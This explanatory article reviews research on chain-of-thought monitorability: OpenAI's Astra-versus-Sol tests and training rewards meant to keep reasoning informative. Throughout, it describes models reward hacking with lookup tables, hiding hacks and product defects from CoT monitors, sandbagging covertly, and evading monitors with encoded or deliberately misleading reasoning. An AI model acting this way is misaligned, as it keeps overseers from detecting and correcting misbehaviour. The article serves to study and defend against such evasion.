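OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on monitorability tests that gave neither model a reason to hide anything. A monitor that read only the CoT performed worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths, and so did one that read everything the model wrote and did. A monitor that saw only actions and answers performed better on Astra.

Most of the drop in CoT monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its CoTs were more often empty or nearly empty, and short ones tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of similar length. Guan and colleagues also found that longer CoTs are generally easier to monitor.

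The gap remained on some medical questions. When OpenAI added a patient's opinion to the question, Astra's answers shifted, but its CoT gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned using the opinion more often than Sol's did. A test of the CoT alone would therefore miss that the answers had become more informative even as the CoT became less so.

Not every gain for the monitor that saw only actions was a real improvement. In SHADE-Arena, which tests secret side tasks, Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding what it had done. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying less hard to hide its actions.

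People outside the company may see less of a model's reasoning. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's, though usually still understandable. It also found that OpenAI's public interface didn't always supply a summary of the reasoning, with up to 80% of summaries missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. An outside monitor that relies on those summaries can fail even if the underlying CoT is informative.

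Accounts differ on why Astra's CoT became less informative. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, attributes the decline to greater control over reasoning on simpler tasks and to solving problems in fewer written steps. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, blamed a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture changes and direct pressure on the CoT as causes.

The LessWrong commentator doubts that capability is the whole explanation. Based on earlier trends, they would have expected a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, far below the 30 minutes AISI measured. They also note that monitorability fell most on tests of destructive actions, secret tasks and health advice, where a model might have something to hide. This argument is weaker than it seems for secret tasks, because the gap in monitorability mostly closed in longer CoTs, but it is stronger for destructive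 actions, where the gap remained.

The November study partly supports both sides. It links no-CoT capability to lower perplexity, which is close to a measure of general capability, but it also identifies architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as influences that developers can change. This doesn't show that each of these influences contributed much to the decline in Astra.

Monitoring has been most reliable on tasks that need a lot of written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra and Sol to secretly solve a mathematics problem during a programming job. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the hidden work. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't do complex reasoning about misbehaviour without its monitors detecting it.

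The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, which stands out in a programming task. A monitor can detect that a model is reasoning and still misidentify the purpose of the reasoning. The LessWrong commentary compares a model's CoT to a revolutionary's notebook, where a list of train times could be useful without revealing the plot.

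Pachocki acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", a line quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI warns in the system card that it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if future models showed similar declines. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI should have less confidence already. OpenAI's results on deliberate underperformance support that view, since the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly.

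## Training reasoning to be informative

If GPT-6 Astra's CoT became less informative without direct pressure on it, keeping graders away from the CoT may not be enough to keep it informative. Some researchers instead reward a model for reasoning that lets a reader predict what it will do, whether or not the reader will like it. A typical monitor's penalty lowers the reward for a CoT that mentions tampering with the tests, whereas training for informativeness raises that reward if the model then tampers with them.

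A related early method rewarded solutions that a weaker checker could follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, on grade-school mathematics alongside a much smaller verifier. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier trained on both, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next. People under time pressure also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. However, the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. The method also needs an answer key, and it tests whether a solution is correct, not whether the text reveals what the model is doing.

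### Measuring what the CoT reveals

Mutual information measures how much easier it is to predict one thing when you know another. For a question q, a CoT c and an output o, it is

I = E[ log π(o | c, q) − log π(o | q) ]

where π(o | q) is the probability of the output averaged over all the CoTs the model might write for that question.

Suppose a model writes a general program in half of its attempts and a lookup table of the expected test results in the other half. Its CoT describes one or the other, equally often. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

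| How often the CoT matches the program | Value when it matches | Value when it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | None | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

A model that describes a general program in every CoT also scores 0, because its CoT never helps a reader tell the two kinds of attempt apart.

Anwar and colleagues turned this measure into a reward. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question, 16 in their main runs. For each response, they compare the probability of the output after its own CoT with the average probability of the same output after all 16 CoTs:

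Î = log π(oᵢ | cᵢ, q) − log[ (1/16) · Σ π(oᵢ | cₖ, q) ]

The model has to score each output 16 times, but it writes no extra text, and the developer needs no labels or monitor. The researchers divide Î by the length of the output, so that long outputs don't earn more, and then scale and cap it:

information reward = min(a · Î, b)

A CoT can help predict the output without helping to predict the property being monitored. For example, a CoT that revealed only which of two variable names a program would use could provide one bit about the output and nothing about hacking. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe mutual information between the CoT and the output as necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. They also prove that if the CoT provides I nats of information about the property being monitored (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it raises the accuracy of an ideal monitor that already has the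 prompt by at most √(2I). For 0.005 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points.

### Adding the reward to faulty tasks

The first test used the three faulty tasks on which a monitor's reward had taught models to hack and to hide the hacking. With the information reward added, the model unlearned hacking on the programming problems and never began hacking on the mathematics problems. When translating theorems into Lean, it still hacked, but much less.

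One mathematics problem asks how much of a small snowball is left when half of a larger one has melted. Without the information reward, the model reached one half in its CoT but answered −50, because any negative number passed. With the reward, it reached one half and gave that as its answer. The right answer is one fifth, so the CoT was a better guide to the model's answer with the reward but was still incorrect.

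The rewards on the programming problems help explain the effect. Passing the visible tests earned 1, the monitor's verdict added or subtracted 1, and the information reward added at most 0.5.

| Attempt | Tests | Monitor | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working general program, described in the CoT | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lookup table, with no clue in the CoT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed general program, described in the CoT | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
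| Lookup table, described in the CoT | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Honest work now earns more than a silent hack if the model can do the work, but a silent hack still earns more than an honest failure. The mathematics runs went better than these rewards would lead one to expect, even though the researchers had kept only problems that another small model solved less than 10% of the time. One reason may be that the information reward has a cap but no floor, so an answer that clashes with its CoT, like −50, can lose a lot of reward. The protection was not completely reliable, as one run with a slightly different setting of a began hacking after about 750 steps.

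Without the monitor's verdict, the first and last rows would both score 1.5. The information reward by itself makes a hack more visible but doesn't reduce the reward for hacking. When Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, the monitor missed fewer hacks but raised more false alarms. Setting the cap too high led some models to produce degenerate text that scored well without solving the task.

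### Repairing damaged models

The same reward can also be used in a separate stage at the end of training, with no reward for solving the task. Anwar and colleagues maximise the information reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for changing the outputs the model gives after a particular CoT. This objective is meant to change the model's reasoning while leaving its behaviour mostly the same.

They first tried this on a version of gpt-oss-120b trained with a length penalty to reason briefly. A judge model graded the coverage of the CoTs from 0 to 1.

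| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy | Coverage | Median CoT (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 0.89 | 886 |
| Compressed | 46% | 0.74 | 256 |
| Compressed, then repaired with β = 0.05 | 47% | 0.81 | 341 |
| Compressed, then repaired with β = 0.01 | 46% | 0.86 | 598 |
| Original, with the information reward | 50% | 0.92 | 950 |

The weaker penalty recovered most of the coverage and left the CoT about a third shorter than the original. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. Coverage is an imperfect measure because it can rise even as a model learns to hide its hacks.

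The next model was one that had learned to hide lookup tables from the monitor. It hacked 95% of the time, and the monitor's accuracy was only 7%. After the repair, the model hacked about 12% of the time and the monitor's accuracy was 79%. This rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the monitor recovered, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have gone from 5% to 88% simply because hacks became rarer. The researchers also report a sharp fall in the monitor's false negative rate, which is better evidence. Reporting g-mean² before and after the repair would have settled whether the monitor recovered.

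The third model had learned concealment from documents. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to act as a customer-support agent for a fictional company whose internal data sometimes revealed a product defect. One set of documents described a policy of hiding defects, and another a monitor that read the CoT for signs of concealment. None showed the model how to disguise its reasoning, but it learned to deny defects without acknowledging them in its CoT. In Anwar and colleagues' reproduction, the model denied the defect in 76% of cases. After 200 training steps with the information reward, it disclosed every defect, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%.

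Again, a monitor that cleared everything would score 100% on a model that no longer lies. The result shows that the training restored honesty, even though the reward does not refer to honesty, but not whether the CoT would reveal a lie if the model told one. For the hacking model, the researchers suggest that the hacks had come to depend on evasive CoTs, so once training made the CoT straightforward, the model naturally went on to write an honest program. The penalty did not discourage this because it compares only outputs that follow the same CoT. The same explanation could apply to the support agent.

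### Effects on undamaged models

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger) recommends making such a stage a regular part of training. It reports that monitorability improved in all three kinds of damaged model. In models with undamaged CoTs, the training made the CoT more relevant to the final answer and made unsafe responses easier to predict for both monitors and probes (simple classifiers that usually read a model's activations).

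The side effects can be large. Anwar and colleagues used the information reward to train Qwen3-32B on prompts that asked for something harmful or deceptive, some of which contained clues that they were tests. The share of prompts the model complied with fell from 34% before training to between 5% and 12% afterwards, though the reward did not favour refusal. The share of CoTs that mentioned being tested rose from 12% to 28% with the strongest penalty on changed outputs, but fell to 7% with the weakest.

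The rise could mean that the model was stating suspicions it already had, or that training had made it more suspicious. The researchers examined the model's activations but could not tell which explanation was right. They ran each setting only once. A developer would welcome the drop in compliance in this case, but it shows that the penalty does not keep behaviour fixed.

### Rewards for admitting an influence

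Fu and colleagues reward models for disclosing a particular influence. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts that differ in one addition, which can be a relevant fact, a suggested answer, a request to answer wrongly or an incentive to lie. Each addition has a target, the outcome it is supposed to produce.

A frozen judge, Qwen3.5-122B, assesses each response in two separate calls. In one, it reads the final answer without the CoT and decides whether the answer hits the target. In the other, it reads the CoT without the answer and decides whether the model cites the addition as a reason and commits to the target. Both calls also include the task, the addition and the target. Monitoring in ordinary use would be harder, because the monitor wouldn't be told which influence to look for.

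| | CoT cites the addition and commits to the target | CoT does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hits the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer misses the target | −2 | 0 |

Let h be the share of answers that hit the target and d the share of those that the CoT discloses. If the model never claims to have followed an addition that it ignored, its average reward is

h · [4d − 2(1 − d)] = h · (6d − 2)

When d is above one third, the reward rises with h. For example, a model that discloses 90% of its hits receives a reward of 3.4 if it always follows the addition, 1.7 if it does so half the time and zero if it never does. In about half of the training pairs, the target is a wrong or deceptive answer, so the scheme rewards the model for underperforming or lying as long as it explains why.

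The reward can also penalize an accurate CoT. The suggested answers in this dataset are all correct, so a model that ignores the suggestion and works out the answer still gives the suggested answer. If its CoT correctly presents the answer as its own work, it gets −2, but it would get +4 for crediting the suggestion. A reward that gave the same score for both kinds of correct monitor verdict would remove the incentive to follow the suggestion. Anwar and colleagues used such a reward as a comparison, with +1 when the monitor was right and −1 when it was wrong, but it requires knowing the truth about every response.

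Fu and colleagues also tried two methods that used a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher had private instructions to explain what role the addition played. In one method, they fine-tuned the model on the teacher's screened responses. In the other, the model wrote its own responses and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. Neither method rewarded the model for obeying the addition, because the teacher could explain that it had rejected or not used it.

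The table gives scores with gpt-oss-120b as the monitor. Each score is the detection rate, corrected for hits that would have happened anyway, multiplied by the true negative rate on prompts with an addition.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | Reinforcement learning | Learning from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
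| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

This score rose in all 27 combinations of three models, three methods and three monitors, and a version based on the stricter lower bound rose in 26. On some tasks, however, the score fell. When Qwen3.5-4B was deliberately giving wrong science answers, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.87 to 0.99 with gpt-oss-120b as the monitor but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.24 with Llama 3.3 70B. A CoT trained to satisfy one judge can therefore mislead another monitor, even if it is clear to a third.

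Fu and colleagues do not report task accuracy, so the effect of this training on it is unknown, and they note that the reward does not guarantee that accuracy will be preserved. One of their examples suggests that the training may also give the model practice in justifying deception, even as it makes the deception easier to detect. In the example, a product manager has to choose the main selling point for an app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data. The original Qwen3.5-9B rejected the deception in its CoT and then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After reinforcement learning, it still promoted the app's privacy, but wrote that the instruction "overrides the ethical implications of the deception". All three monitors then detected the deception every time.

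### Predicting the output without revealing its cause

The information reward tests whether the CoT affects the output. The model generates its output conditioned on the CoT, so scoring that output after a different CoT measures the effect, much as Causal Importance of Reasoning does by truncating the CoT. But the reward doesn't show why the model wrote that CoT. If a colleague's opinion leads a model to argue for the wrong diagnosis, its clinical argument may predict the diagnosis perfectly without ever mentioning the colleague.

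Training on counterfactual inputs tries to close this gap. If the pen model writes only "The answer is £8," a reader knows its answer but can't predict what it would answer if three pens cost £3. A CoT that multiplies four groups by the price lets the reader predict £12. If the model had instead copied £8 from a file, it would probably still answer £8, and the wrong prediction would show that the CoT didn't match how the model got its answer. Hase and Potts (2026) train models with feedback from such predictions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. According to Fu and colleagues, Hase and Potts trained and tested only on questions with two options, where a guess is right half the time. The method also depends on choosing the right change to the input, because varying the price would not reveal whether a colleague's opinion influenced the answer.

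### When hacking always pays

The output reward can also make a model hack so consistently that the information reward gives it little incentive to admit the hack. A CoT can't provide more information about whether a model hacks than there is uncertainty to remove. The maximum is 1 bit if the model hacks in half of its attempts at a question, 0.29 bits if it hacks in 95% of them, and zero if it always hacks. Yan and Hewitt's models, for example, exceeded the word limit every time under a misspecified reward, so they would have gained no information reward from admitting it. Other details of the output can still vary, and a CoT can be informative about those without mentioning the hack. This may be why the repair worked on a model that hacked 95% of the time. Reward description training doesn't have this problem, because it gives the model a description of the reward to reason about.

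A model can also satisfy the reward in a private code, because the reward uses the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its CoT, and its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about 60%. With it, five runs produced three kinds of behaviour:

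- In one run, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote out all its steps.
- In three, it still partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by planting mistakes in its CoT that it then ignored.
- In one, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't interpret. This run had the highest mutual information of all, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

The collapse in the last run suggests that small models are bad at encoded reasoning, which gives some protection for now. But the information reward doesn't measure whether a monitor can understand the CoT. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, so that a CoT only the model that wrote it can read would get no reward. They have not tested this, and expect it to make the reward harder to estimate and optimise.
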